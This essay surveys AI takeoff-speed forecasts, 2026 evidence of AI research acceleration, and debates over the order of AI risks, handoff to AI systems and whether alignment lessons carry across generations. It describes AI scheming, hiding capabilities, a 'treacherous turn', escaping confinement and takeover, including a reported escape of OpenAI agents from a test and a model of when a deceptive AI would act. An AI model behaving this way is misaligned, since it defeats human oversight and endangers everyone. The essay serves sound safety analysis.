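Tom Davidson's 2023 report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* measures takeoff by what AI is able to do. Takeoff starts when AI could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and ends when it could perform all of them. Davidson's median estimate was that this would take about three years. Sarma and colleagues explain that the period is short because even partial automation speeds up the research that leads to full automation. They add that the estimate depends largely on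 how fast automation is assumed to proceed.

A gradual rise in automation could feel abrupt. Suppose AI does a fraction $f$ of research tasks instantly and people move to the remaining ones. Research then goes $1/(1-f)$ times as fast, which is 1.25 times at 20% automation, twice at 50%, ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. Because most of the acceleration comes at the end, people tracking the share of tasks automated would have much more warning than people tracking the pace of research, who would notice little during the first half of Davidson's interval.

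### The evidence from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress has become self-sustaining, meaning that more capable AI makes progress accelerate even without additional people or chips. This happens if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{research gained from abler AI} \times \text{ability gained from better algorithms} > 1$$

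Each quantity is a ratio of percentage changes. In the simple model, automated research rises in proportion to software, so the last two quantities multiply to 1 and the condition becomes $r > 1$. Today people still do much of the research, and the middle quantity has to be estimated.

The effect of better AI on research productivity is the hardest of the three quantities to measure, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year. For the last quantity they use 6.5, based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. With these values, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores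 one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

The observed productivity gain is about 9% per point, compounded, since Claude models gained 16 points after February 2025 and Anthropic's engineers later said that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated, so the true figure may be lower. But it is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may have added more per point than earlier ones.

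The comparison is sensitive to the return to research. At 1.9, the highest of Chan and colleagues' central values, the threshold would be about 8% and AI would already have passed it, although the two papers measure research effort slightly differently. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues likewise conclude that AI hasn't reached the threshold but is probably approaching it.

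Evidence from inside Anthropic has moved in the same direction. The company had earlier found no sustained twofold acceleration. According to thezvi, its estimates rose in the autumn from at least 1.5 times the former pace to about 1.7. In November METR estimated 1.9, with a confidence interval that includes 2, so a doubling is possible but not established. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

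If it lasts, a pace 1.9 times the old one would nearly halve the length of every stage. It doesn't prove that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because a single step up to a faster but constant pace would produce the same number. The Indian Express reports that AI's contribution has been growing, which is some evidence against a single step. It also reports that METR saw no sign of major bottlenecks ahead. That finding is very relevant to the limits that the simple model omits, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic promised the company's own analysis within weeks, according to ETV Bharat.

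There were good reasons for doubt before November. In September, the technology writer Ramez Naam asked where the intelligence explosion was, and he saw the scores of OpenAI's models on real research tasks as flat. Chan and colleagues, who are far more worried, note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Progress in publicly released models showed no clear change of pace, except for a possible jump with Claude Mythos, and much of the case for acceleration rests on models that Anthropic has not released. Naam's reading is still a useful warning that a rising index needn't mean equal progress on the hardest research.

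Some forecasters changed their minds quickly. In its second-quarter update, the AI Futures Project said that its timelines had become only slightly shorter. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists the project's November update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026, according to thezvi. Faster progress than expected is a reason to take short stages more seriously, but no one can tell from one year of it whether the next stage will last months or years.

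### From capability to social change

Even if a takeoff in the laboratory were very fast, its effects could take much longer to reach everyone else. Sarma and colleagues separate three events that forecasters often treat as one. A capability exists when an AI system first has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when the capability is part of widely used products or workplaces. Social transformation begins when the capability measurably affects areas such as productivity, jobs or national security.

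The gaps between these events can be long. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before it raised productivity across manufacturing. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

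Sarma and colleagues also compare two answers from Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues assume that the later date depends on deployment as well as capability. That is doubtful, because Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. The 69-year gap is probably due more to the wording of the questions than to how slowly the economy adopts new machines.

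AI could spread faster than electricity did, since companies can deliver software over the internet and capable AI systems might help with their own adoption. Progress could also remain uneven. Cunningham and colleagues think it more likely that AI will first accelerate in areas where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics, and improve slowly at messier work. The milestones in AI research might then come within months of each other, with years between the corresponding changes in hospitals or on building sites.

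The public does not see the early part of a stage, because developers have more capable models before they release them. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and that these models were behind the acceleration METR described. A government that assessed the state of AI by the products on sale would have been assessing older systems.

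AI can also cause harm before it is deployed. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test. Sarma and colleagues therefore want to base safety and security decisions on AI's capabilities, while policies on jobs and education can follow economic changes, which leave more time to observe and adjust.

Defences can also be slower than the dangers they are meant to stop. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that speeds up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus copies itself and spreads without help, but people have to manufacture, transport and inject each dose of vaccine.

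## In what order are the hard problems supposed to come?

Some defences take years to build, so it matters which dangers will arrive first. But work on them may have to start in a different order. If a danger arrives at time $t$ and the defence takes $d$ to build, work has to begin by $t-d$. Suppose a software flaw will become dangerous in 2029 and takes six months to fix, while a struggle between governments over AI will become dangerous in 2032 and takes five years of treaty talks to prevent. The diplomats have to start in 2027, more than a year before the programmers, even though their problem arrives later.

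### Bostrom's takeover and a wider list of catastrophes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom divides an AI takeover into four phases in *Superintelligence* (2014). In the pre-criticality phase, programmers do most of the work of improving a "seed AI". The recursive self-improvement phase begins when the AI becomes better at designing AI than the programmers are. In the covert phase, it makes a long-term plan and hides its abilities, and it may talk or hack its way out of confinement. The overt phase begins when it is strong enough not to need secrecy.

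The harm comes in the last phase, but people have to work on preventing it in the first. An AI that is waiting for a chance to stop cooperating behaves just like a cooperative one. Bostrom calls the moment when it stops the "treacherous turn". He concludes that people must know how to control such a system before it starts to improve itself, and that they may get only one try.

*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) starts from a timeline by Bostrom and Yudkowsky and adds several dozen ways AI could end civilization. It sorts these by how powerful the AI is and by who or what causes the disaster. Because AI grows more powerful over time, the level of power in each scenario indicates roughly how long people have to prepare. Knowing the cause helps people choose preventive measures, which differ for a careless programmer,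 a terrorist group and an arms race.

Turchin and Denkenberger's first stage is narrow AI, which is dangerous mainly through human error and misuse. Examples include drone swarms, and computer viruses that write convincing phishing emails and adapt to many kinds of hardware. Methods for controlling superintelligence would probably be useless at this stage, since narrow AI depends on people. The next stage, "young AI", is slightly above human level and already improving itself. It may turn on its makers, escape from confinement and hide while it gathers strength. Mature AI has taken over the Earth, and the danger then lies in its goals, since it might pursue something worthless, misread what people value, obey a malevolent group or fight another AI. They expect the risk to peak between the first self-improving AI and the moment when one or more AI systems gain global power.

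The narrow stage is a useful addition because it shows that postponing one problem can make another worse. If superintelligence takes longer to arrive, people have more time to work on alignment, but they also install more robots and connected devices that a virus could attack.

The middle of the sequence has matched events less well. In the baseline timeline, the AI rebels before it escapes. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a test, but nobody has shown that they wanted power over anything larger, so an escape evidently doesn't require a rebellion. Turchin and Denkenberger allow that some scenarios may skip some stages.

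### Karnofsky's deployment problem

In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023), Holden Karnofsky describes two phases. People first have to build "human-level-ish" AI systems, only about as capable as a person, that are both powerful and safe. He thinks this could turn out to be trivial or extremely hard. People then face the deployment problem, which is that somebody else may deploy dangerous systems even though the technology to make safe ones exists.

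Karnofsky had worked out both phases in more detail a year earlier, using an imaginary company called Magma. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky 2022) deals with the alignment phase. Magma has to weigh action risk, the harm its own systems might do, against inaction risk, the harm other people's systems might do while it waits. It is between six months and two years ahead of its competitors.

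His *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis* (2022) divides the whole period into three phases and adds an international agency that monitors AI projects. In the first phase, Magma works on alignment, protects its models from theft and makes deals with competitors to reduce the pressure to race. It also decides which findings to share and with whom, because a safety finding can help a careless company build a more powerful system. The second phase begins when Magma has systems that are powerful and unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It uses them to reduce the risk from other developers' systems and tries to prevent misuse of its own. If this isn't enough, governments may have to suppress dangerous projects, in the extreme case by cyberattack or the threat of military force.

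A major worry in the third phase is that some individuals or governments may use the new technology to seize power and make their rule permanent. Misaligned AI is no longer a major worry by then.

Karnofsky expects a series of alignment problems for systems of different abilities, not a day on which somebody "solves" alignment. Some systems may be easy to align but not very powerful. The second phase therefore begins with a judgement about particular systems in particular uses, and alignment research continues throughout it.

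Karnofsky hopes that a small lead for cautious developers will grow until safe systems greatly outnumber dangerous ones. The cautious developers' systems could improve safety research and monitoring, and wide use would earn them the money to stay ahead. This would fail if a few dangerous systems could do more damage than many safe ones could prevent, which Karnofsky finds plausible but doesn't think should be the default guess. He also sees a lot of value in a careful company that stays close to the front, and discloses that his wife is president of Anthropic. Readers may want to discount that view somewhat, but the division into two problems doesn't depend on which company leads.

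### Carlsmith's goals and waystations

Carlsmith begins his 2025 series on solving the alignment problem by separating two goals. "Safety" means avoiding a loss of control, and "Benefits" means gaining access to most of the good that superintelligence could do. A civilization that achieves both has won, while one that achieves only Safety has reached what he calls a "costly non-failure", which he would accept if necessary.

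He also distinguishes three ways of staying safe. People avoid the alignment problem if they never build superintelligent agents. They handle it if they build such agents but can use them safely only for a few tasks, such as mathematics. They solve it if they can safely get the agents' main benefits. Avoiding the problem doesn't necessarily mean giving up those benefits, since large numbers of fast AI systems only slightly better than people might cure many of the diseases that superintelligent agents could.

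He cares most about benefits that help with the transition itself, such as advice on how to make the next generation of AI safe, so he sets a fairly low bar for "solving" alignment. People need only learn to use a system that barely counts as superintelligent. That system can then help them with more powerful ones, or warn them that it can't find a safe way to go further.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, gives a simple model of the route. Each developer $i$ has a capability frontier $C_i$, the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range $S_i$, the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. To avoid disaster, the world needs

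$$C_i(t) \le S_i(t) \quad \text{for every developer } i \text{ at every time } t$$

Safety research raises $S_i$, and restraint holds $C_i$ down. People can't observe either quantity directly, so they also need good risk evaluation. Karnofsky's deployment problem corresponds to the words "for every developer", since one company that exceeds its safety range can endanger everyone else.

Carlsmith calls the intermediate goals "waystations". They include a global pause, a safety-minded coalition of countries, better ways of looking inside AI systems, and AI that can do alignment research. He thinks it should be clear why reaching a good waystation makes the rest of the route much easier.

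People who agree about the goal can still disagree about the order of the milestones. As Carlsmith understands it, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a global pause first and enhanced human minds second. One such mind might be a software copy of a human brain, accurate enough to preserve its abilities and motives. The copy could work very fast and would start out with human values, so it would be an attractive alignment researcher. But the technology might take a long time, so this order depends on the pause. Carlsmith is especially interested in automated alignment researchers, which may arrive much sooner but don't come with human motives.

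### Problems that remain if alignment works

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse broaden the list in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which considers what would happen if AI compressed a century of technological progress into less than a decade. Besides AI takeover, their "grand challenges" include new weapons of mass destruction, extreme concentration of power, the moral and legal status of digital minds, and rights to resources in space. Perfect alignment would not settle any of these other challenges, and an obedient AI could make it easier for a small group to seize power.

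MacAskill and Moorhouse sort the challenges partly by whether they can wait. People can leave some to superintelligent advisers. Others will arrive before such advisers exist, or will depend on early decisions that are hard to reverse. For example, if a few companies or countries claim most of the resources in space, good advice on how to share them may come too late.

The table below compares the five sequences. Some entries in its last column are inferences, because Bostrom, like Turchin and Denkenberger, describes the dangers in more detail than the order of preparations.

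| Source | Stage | Main problem | What must be ready beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Self-improvement, then covert preparation | An AI outgrows its designers and hides its aims | Reliable control over its goals or its options |
| Bostrom | Overt implementation | The AI no longer needs human cooperation | Everything, since correction is too late |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | Narrow AI | Accidents, misuse and AI viruses | Secure hardware and monitoring of likely attackers |
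| Turchin and Denkenberger | Young AI | The AI turns on its makers and escapes | Alignment and containment |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | Mature AI | Bad goals, or war between AI systems | Goals that remain safe in an AI with global power |
| Karnofsky | Before safe, powerful AI | Aligning the first such systems | Security, deals between companies and a method of testing |
| Karnofsky | As safe, powerful AI arrives | Other people's dangerous systems | A lead for cautious developers, and monitoring |
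| Karnofsky | Low risk of misalignment | People who use AI to seize power | Limits on misuse and a balance of power |
| Carlsmith | On the way to superintelligence | Keeping capability within the safety range | Safety research, risk evaluation and restraint |
| Carlsmith | Beyond the first superintelligence | Deciding whether and how to go further | Safe superintelligent help |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Before trustworthy superintelligent advice | Weapons, concentrated power and early claims | Laws and institutions that can't wait |
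| MacAskill and Moorhouse | After such advice becomes available | The challenges that people could postpone | Leaders who will use the advice |

Bostrom's account requires the most preparation before the first crossing. Karnofsky's requires less, because he expects the first human-level systems to help with what follows. The difference depends partly on how much can be done between the arrival of human-level AI and the arrival of far more capable AI. Karnofsky accepts that this period might last only months, but thinks millions of digital workers could get a lot done in that time.

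The order also depends on whether an AI workforce grows by adding more copies or by making each system more capable. Karnofsky notes that a rapid increase in the number of human-level systems poses fewer alignment problems than a rapid increase in the ability of each. In Bostrom's account, one system keeps getting smarter, so the AI helpers of one month may not understand the systems of the next.

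### Handoff

Using early systems to solve the problems of later ones leads to handoff, the point at which people rely on AI for work they can no longer fully check. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a nearly complete handoff, in which AI systems would do almost all the work of building and aligning their successors, protect against outside dangers and make the strategic decisions. People would keep the right to correct them and would still decide long-term questions, such as how to govern the Earth.

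Redwood Research would hand off to systems barely capable enough to do the job, at about the level of top human experts. Such systems might already run more than 30 times as fast as a person, so speed wouldn't require greater intelligence, which would add risk. Less capable systems are also easier to check, less able to take over and less likely to be scheming (pretending to be aligned while seeking power for their own ends).

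For handoff, the systems would need to be more than obedient. They would have to work faithfully on vague, open-ended problems that give little feedback, and use good judgement when the evidence is thin. Redwood Research mostly sets scheming aside as a separate problem, although scheming accounts for a large part of the difficulty. Handoff therefore depends partly on solving a problem left over from the previous stage.

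The first systems don't have to be perfect if each generation makes the next one more trustworthy. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation passes on 80% of its flaws. After ten generations, about 11% remain. If each generation instead makes the flaws 20% worse, they are about six times as serious after ten. Redwood Research hopes that systems that start out good enough will improve over generations, in what it calls a "Basin of Good Deference", but it isn't sure exactly how the basin works or how hard it is to reach.

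Handoff can also be partial. People might let AI systems run experiments while still choosing the strategy themselves, then hand over strategy too when later systems become better at it. At Anthropic, people still supervised the research that Claude led in August 2026, so this was delegation and not yet a full handoff. Full handoff becomes tempting when human supervision is so slow that a company that insists on it falls behind.

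A careful group needs a lead over its rivals because staying trustworthy takes extra work. Redwood Research calls the extra work a tax and measures it as a fraction of the effort that goes into capability. If the group's lead before step $n$ is $L_n$, then its lead afterwards is

$$L_{n+1} = L_n - \tau_n c_n + b_n$$

where $c_n$ is the time that a careless rival needs for the step, $\tau_n$ is the tax, and $b_n$ is any time that the AI systems gain by other means, such as an agreement with the rival. Suppose that a rival takes a month for each step. At a tax of 100%, the careful group takes two months and loses a month of its lead, so a two-month lead lasts for two steps. If the tax then halves with every step, the total loss never quite reaches two months, and the same lead is enough.

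Redwood Research expects the tax to fall, because safety work seems to gain more from extra thinking, and less from extra computing power, than capability work does. If so, the shortage of experimental computing power that Chan and colleagues describe would help safety research keep pace. Redwood Research also guesses that well-chosen systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with about a month's lead. This very hopeful guess assumes a good start, and Redwood Research says that a rushed handoff would pose huge risks.

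The strategy depends on work that people can't check. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding good answers, and for much of alignment research nobody can reliably tell which answers are good. A system could learn to give answers that impress its graders. AI is also likely to master checkable tasks first. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested, for example, were far better at engineering than at open-ended research. A company might see that skill and hand off the work to systems that don't yet have the judgement for it.

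Having one AI system check another doesn't remove the difficulty, because people still have to know when to believe the checker. Karnofsky nevertheless thinks that modest progress on methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, could make training signals much more accurate. He is also more hopeful about automating a line of research when people have already done a lot of work on it. Researchers can prepare for handoff now by developing methods and examples for AI systems to build on.

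Carlsmith answers a related worry by saying that if well-meaning superintelligent systems can't find a safe way to go further, people would not have found one either. This is reasonable if the systems try their hardest and admit when they fail. But a false assurance of safety is worse than no answer, because people may act on it. Carlsmith also points out that the power people willingly give to AI makes later misbehaviour more effective. A system can sabotage a laboratory's security much more easily if it already does most of the security work.

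Handoff seems hard to defend as a first choice, and Redwood Research would much rather have more time. Handoff looks better when the alternative is to let a careless competitor reach the next stage first, or to keep people in charge of research they can no longer follow. Before such a choice arises, alignment researchers can help most by reducing the share of the work that nobody can check.

### Does solving alignment lead to proliferation?

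In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), the alignment researcher Seth Herd asks what happens if the first problem turns out to be solvable. Herd expects the first AGI systems to follow their owners' orders, because people in charge of AI projects like power and obedience is probably easier to build than good values. If progress is fairly slow, the first owners may be unable or unwilling to stop everyone else from building AGI. More and more people would then control systems that can improve themselves, until somebody ordered one to hide, grow stronger and take over.

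Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once, in which whoever attacks first probably wins. The number of players matters a great deal. If each of $N$ owners has an independent chance $p$ of attacking in a given year, the chance of at least one attack is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If $p$ is 1%, the yearly risk is about 5% with five owners and 63% with a hundred. Over ten years, the risk with five owners is about 39%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Herd thinks people might survive with a handful of government-controlled systems, though not indefinitely. His closest comparison is nuclear weapons, which only nine countries have.

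One reader objected that the argument contradicts itself. If an attacker can defeat everyone and stay in power, the first owner of an AGI could use the same ability to prevent further AGI projects, which people in the field call a "pivotal act". Herd replied that such an act may be possible but bloody, and that decent people would put it off while a ruthless person might act first. After the discussion, he changed his forecast and concluded that the first groups to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one.

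With that change, the problem after alignment would be a few people using force to keep a technology from everyone else. This is closer to the concentration of power that worries MacAskill and Moorhouse than to proliferation. Herd hopes that these people would declare a global moratorium and share the benefits widely. His argument also assumes that attackers have the advantage. If owners of AGI could defend themselves easily, having many of them would be much less dangerous.

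Partial progress on alignment can also do harm. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a "dangerous valley", where a system is safe enough for its developer to want to deploy it but not safe enough for society to benefit. Suppose that deployment is worth 10 units each to the developer and to society, that a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm to society, and that the developer would bear a tenth of that harm. The developer gains on average if the chance of disaster is below 10%, while society gains only if it is below 1%. Improving alignment enough to reduce the risk from 15% to 5% would therefore lead the developer to deploy a system that society would be better off without.

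*Safeguarding the Safeguards* also lists the "bad principal" problem, in which better alignment helps an owner who wants to misuse the system. Neither problem is a reason to give up on alignment, because a misaligned system can be disastrous in anyone's hands. But laws on liability and rules about who may control such systems need to be ready when alignment starts to work. Solving alignment in Carlsmith's sense may also not be enough, because one developer can do so and the world can still lose control soon afterwards, perhaps because of another developer's AI.

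### Which kind of transformative AI comes first?

All these sequences lead towards a single very powerful kind of AI, but AI may transform other things first. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) compares three paths. On the first, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough suddenly produces superintelligence. On the second, it speeds up the economy and much of science for some time before an intelligence explosion begins. On the third, it first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. The third path continues Harari and colleagues' account of feeds and chatbots, but it could turn out well, because people might understand their situation better than anyone can today.

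How people should prepare depends on which change comes first. If superintelligence comes suddenly, today's institutions will have to face it, so people should get ready to automate safety research and perhaps to slow down together. If the economy changes first, different people may be in power by the time AGI arrives, governments may be struggling to keep up, and society will have learned something by trial and error about managing AI agents. If decision-making changes first, large-scale agreements that look hopeless now may become feasible, unless the new tools mislead the people who use them.

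Forethought thinks the sudden path gets too much attention because it is easier to picture. Technologies rarely improve in large jumps, so weaker AI will probably change the world a good deal before AGI arrives. People who prepare for the sudden path can reply that few others will, so their work counts for more. Forethought accepts this as a consideration but often finds the proposed interventions underwhelming.

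The evidence from 2026 supports the sudden path more than Forethought did. Progress at Anthropic has accelerated, while most executives in a survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues had seen no effect from AI on their own firms. AI research therefore seems to be changing before most of the economy. But the change has hardly been silent, since the companies publish figures on it. The survey also covers years when the models were weaker.

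People may also be able to influence the order. They could invest in tools for forecasting and negotiation, or get useful ones adopted sooner, so that society has them before it faces superintelligence. Forethought adds that work on early changes may have more effect than work on later ones, because early changes are easier to predict and huge numbers of AI workers may eventually take up the later problems. Forethought recognizes an exception for late problems that take a long time to prepare for.

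The influence is limited because a tool that helps governments negotiate probably runs on the same general-purpose models that speed up AI research, so paying for better models could bring both changes forward. It is safer to fund work that isn't used in the research race, such as testing whether forecasting tools are reliable or training officials to use them.

Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, the newsletter version of the article, adds in a footnote that the transformations won't generally be separate events and may run in parallel at different speeds. "First" then means first to reach some chosen level, and a different level could reverse the order. For example, AI might first influence what most voters read, then do most AI research, and only later noticeably improve how voters decide.

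## Do lessons from one stage carry over to the next?

Handoff makes sense only if people have learned enough from earlier AI systems to know which later ones they can trust. Most plans for a gradual transition depend on the same kind of learning, in which developers find the faults in one generation of AI, fix them, and take better methods to the next. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that this process will break down at the step where failure is fatal.

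### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into two periods. In the first, AI systems are too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing the systems' goals, so people who make a mistake can study it and do better. In the second, a superintelligence would succeed if it tried to kill everyone, so it must never try, and a bad enough mistake would leave nobody alive to study it.

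MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), a separate essay, makes a similar case. The argument needs five premises:

1. AI systems will at some point be able to overpower people.
2. After that point, a serious failure of alignment is fatal, so nobody gets a second try.
3. People can therefore test their methods only on systems from before that point.
4. The later systems, or their circumstances, differ in ways that affect whether the methods work.
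5. Nobody understands AI minds well enough to predict the effect of those differences.

Alignment methods must therefore work the first time, under conditions in which nobody has tried them. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that they almost certainly won't work. Many of their critics accept the first premise, and the next two nearly follow from the definitions of the two periods. Most of the dispute is about the last two premises.

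The main reason for the fourth premise is that a system's options change. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in the book's online supplement, which a reader copied into the discussion of Barak's *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Suppose you were thinking of making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country. You could first make him the pretend dictator of a town and see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople are watching Bob and can throw him out, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. An AI that can't take over has a similar reason to behave well until it can, a pattern Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

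Other problems may not appear in weaker systems. Training that rewards good answers, for example, fails only once people can't judge the answers. And if an AI designs its own successors, their internal workings may differ from anything researchers have studied. Researchers could build simulations that make an AI believe it can take over, but they would need a theory of its mind to know whether it was fooled. They could fully test that theory only by giving a system a real chance to take over.

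Engineers sometimes succeed on the first try. Some space probes, for example, work in conditions that nobody can fully reproduce on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to well-tested theories of how the machinery behaves, which AI researchers don't have.

Even a method that carries over perfectly might not be enough, because a stronger model may need to be more closely aligned than a weaker one. One commenter on Barak's review imagines two models whose goals are equally close to what humanity wants. The weaker one can pursue its goals only by doing mostly helpful things, while the stronger one can get rid of people and arrange the world to suit its slightly different goals.

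### The case for learning by degrees

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, thinks the book treats a continuous process as if it had only two stages. In his review, he argues that AI systems have improved quickly but without sudden breaks, and that different skills pass human level at different times. He expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of today's. If so, people can see which safety methods keep working as models grow, and replace the others before much depends on them.

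Barak extends the story of Bob to many generations of Bobs, all doing real work. The first ones handle short programming jobs, later ones do the work of interns and then of managers, and one may eventually be the actual mayor of a town. Barak argues that for Yudkowsky and Soares to be right, every generation would have to seem perfectly helpful until the last. The Bobs would have to hide their intentions every time while still failing at plenty of other tasks. He finds this very unlikely, though not impossible.

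If alignment methods fail to keep up, he expects accidents to grow in number and severity, perhaps exponentially, long before one could kill everyone. People might explain these accidents away, in which case humanity would have had "many shots and missed them all" rather than only one.

This view is more demanding than the idea that safety takes care of itself as people use AI, which Barak's *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025) begins by rejecting. He compares AI with aviation, where everyone has always wanted planes not to crash, yet deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall by about two orders of magnitude. AI may change as much in ten years as transport would from bicycles to spaceships. On his account, people can learn from use, but they have to invest in it and do it quickly.

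Clara Collier makes a related objection to the book in *More Was Possible* (2025), writing that if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, people will have more than one shot at alignment. She thinks the book's argument needs a sudden leap in AI ability, and that Yudkowsky and Soares hardly defend this assumption. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent years there. Collier also points out that developers have learned to control some bad behaviour. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, under the name Sydney, tried to break up a journalist's marriage, and such open hostility is now very rare. But she doesn't expect the techniques that fixed Sydney to be enough for far more capable systems.

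Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, asks why there should be a clean break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI so strong that building it is a point of no return. Without such a break, each generation could help make the next one safe. Kraus also doubts that the rest of society would stay unchanged as AI advanced. In the book's story about Sable, a fictional AI that takes over the world, intelligence agencies blame human hackers for its attacks, and nobody suspects that an AI started a plague. Kraus finds this implausible if AI had already caused visible trouble for years.

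The philosopher William MacAskill objects to the certainty. In a comment on Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), he puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%, and favours doing many things that each reduce it a little, including slowing down an intelligence explosion. He asks how anyone can be confident that all the work people might do, with extra time and help from human-level AI, will be insufficient. One reader asked in reply how anyone can be confident that it will be enough. That is a fair question to put to a company that wants to build superintelligence, but it doesn't show that the chance of failure is above 90%, as MIRI's research leaders estimate it is if governments don't step in.

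### The first step that nobody can take back

In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms (2025) replies that gradual progress doesn't give anyone a second try. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid detected so late that people have time for only one attempt to deflect it. Everything they know about spacecraft is relevant to that attempt. He therefore rejects Collier's summary of the book, in which work on current systems is irrelevant to superintelligence. He thinks this work is useful but insufficient, and he would like more people to do it. Catching a weaker AI that tried to take over would teach people something, but it would not give them experience with one that could succeed.

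A commenter on Barak's review argued that as AI grows stronger, the probability that a given failure kills everyone changes continuously. The number of tries does not, because there is no plausible AI that kills everyone only if people fail to align it three times in a row. The probability can rise smoothly from one model to the next, but some model will still be the first whose failure nobody survives.

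Harms and this commenter are right about that. But the existence of a first irreversible step says nothing about how dangerous the step is, and smaller steps could make it much less so. Suppose that going from today's AI to AI that can overpower people in one jump would carry a probability $F$ that alignment methods fail. If the same change comes in $k$ equal, independent steps, the risk at each is

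$$1-(1-F)^{1/k}$$

With $F$ at 50% and ten steps, the chance of failure at each step is about 7%. If people notice and repair every failure in the first nine steps, only a failure at the tenth can be fatal, and the overall danger falls from 50% to about 7%.

But development would continue after the crossing. If ten more steps of the same size followed, a failure would be fatal at any of the eleven steps from the crossing onwards, and the total risk would be about 53%. Small steps greatly reduce the risk of the crossing itself, but people would also need to stop soon afterwards or get enough help from the first trustworthy systems to make the later steps safer.

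Yudkowsky and Soares would also reject the assumption that the steps are equal. The critical step might be only a tiny gain in ability, but it would be the one at which betrayal starts to benefit the AI.

### How alike, and how visible

The two sides therefore disagree about how much adjacent generations resemble each other in the respects that matter for alignment. Another commenter says that a machine built in America usually works in Australia without being tested there, because nothing about Australia affects how it runs. To show that alignment methods will fail at the crossing, Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that AI's new ability to take over is more like the vacuum of space than like Australia. The story about Bob is a good reason to think so if an AI is already hiding hostile goals. It's a much weaker reason if earlier training worked and the AI has no such goals, because a new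 opportunity to take over would then change little.

They also disagree about whether failures would show before they become fatal. In the same discussion, a commenter offers a simple model. Suppose an AI tries to take over only when it thinks its chance of success has reached some threshold $\theta$, and that its real chance rises by one percentage point a day. People try to provoke an early attempt by making it overestimate its chance by $m$ points. It then acts when its real chance is

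$$p = \theta - m$$

If the AI acts once it thinks it has a 23% chance of success, and the deception makes it overestimate that chance by 5 points, it acts on day 18, when its real chance is 18%. People then have an 82% chance of surviving to study what happened. If the threshold is 99%, it acts when its real chance is 94%, and people have a 6% chance of surviving. In both cases its ability grows by the same small amount every day, and it behaves perfectly until it acts. Nobody knows what threshold a real system would have, or whether it would have one.

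Barak replies that the model contains a single AI that cares only about taking over, whereas in reality there will be many copies, from several companies, and some will give themselves away. If 500 copies each had an independent 1% chance of getting caught, somebody would almost certainly catch one. But copies of the same AI tend to reason alike, so their chances aren't independent, and if one avoids a mistake, the others may avoid it too.

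There may also be a range of ability in which AI systems can hide their intentions reliably but can't yet take over. One commenter warns that researchers could then study only schemers below that range, which are bad at hiding, and would have to hope that their methods work on the others. If a training method made scheming disappear from their tests, they wouldn't know whether it had removed the scheming or made the systems better at hiding it. Barak agrees that scheming is among the hardest things to study, but thinks researchers can still learn something useful about it from current and upcoming models, even if only that it is getting worse.

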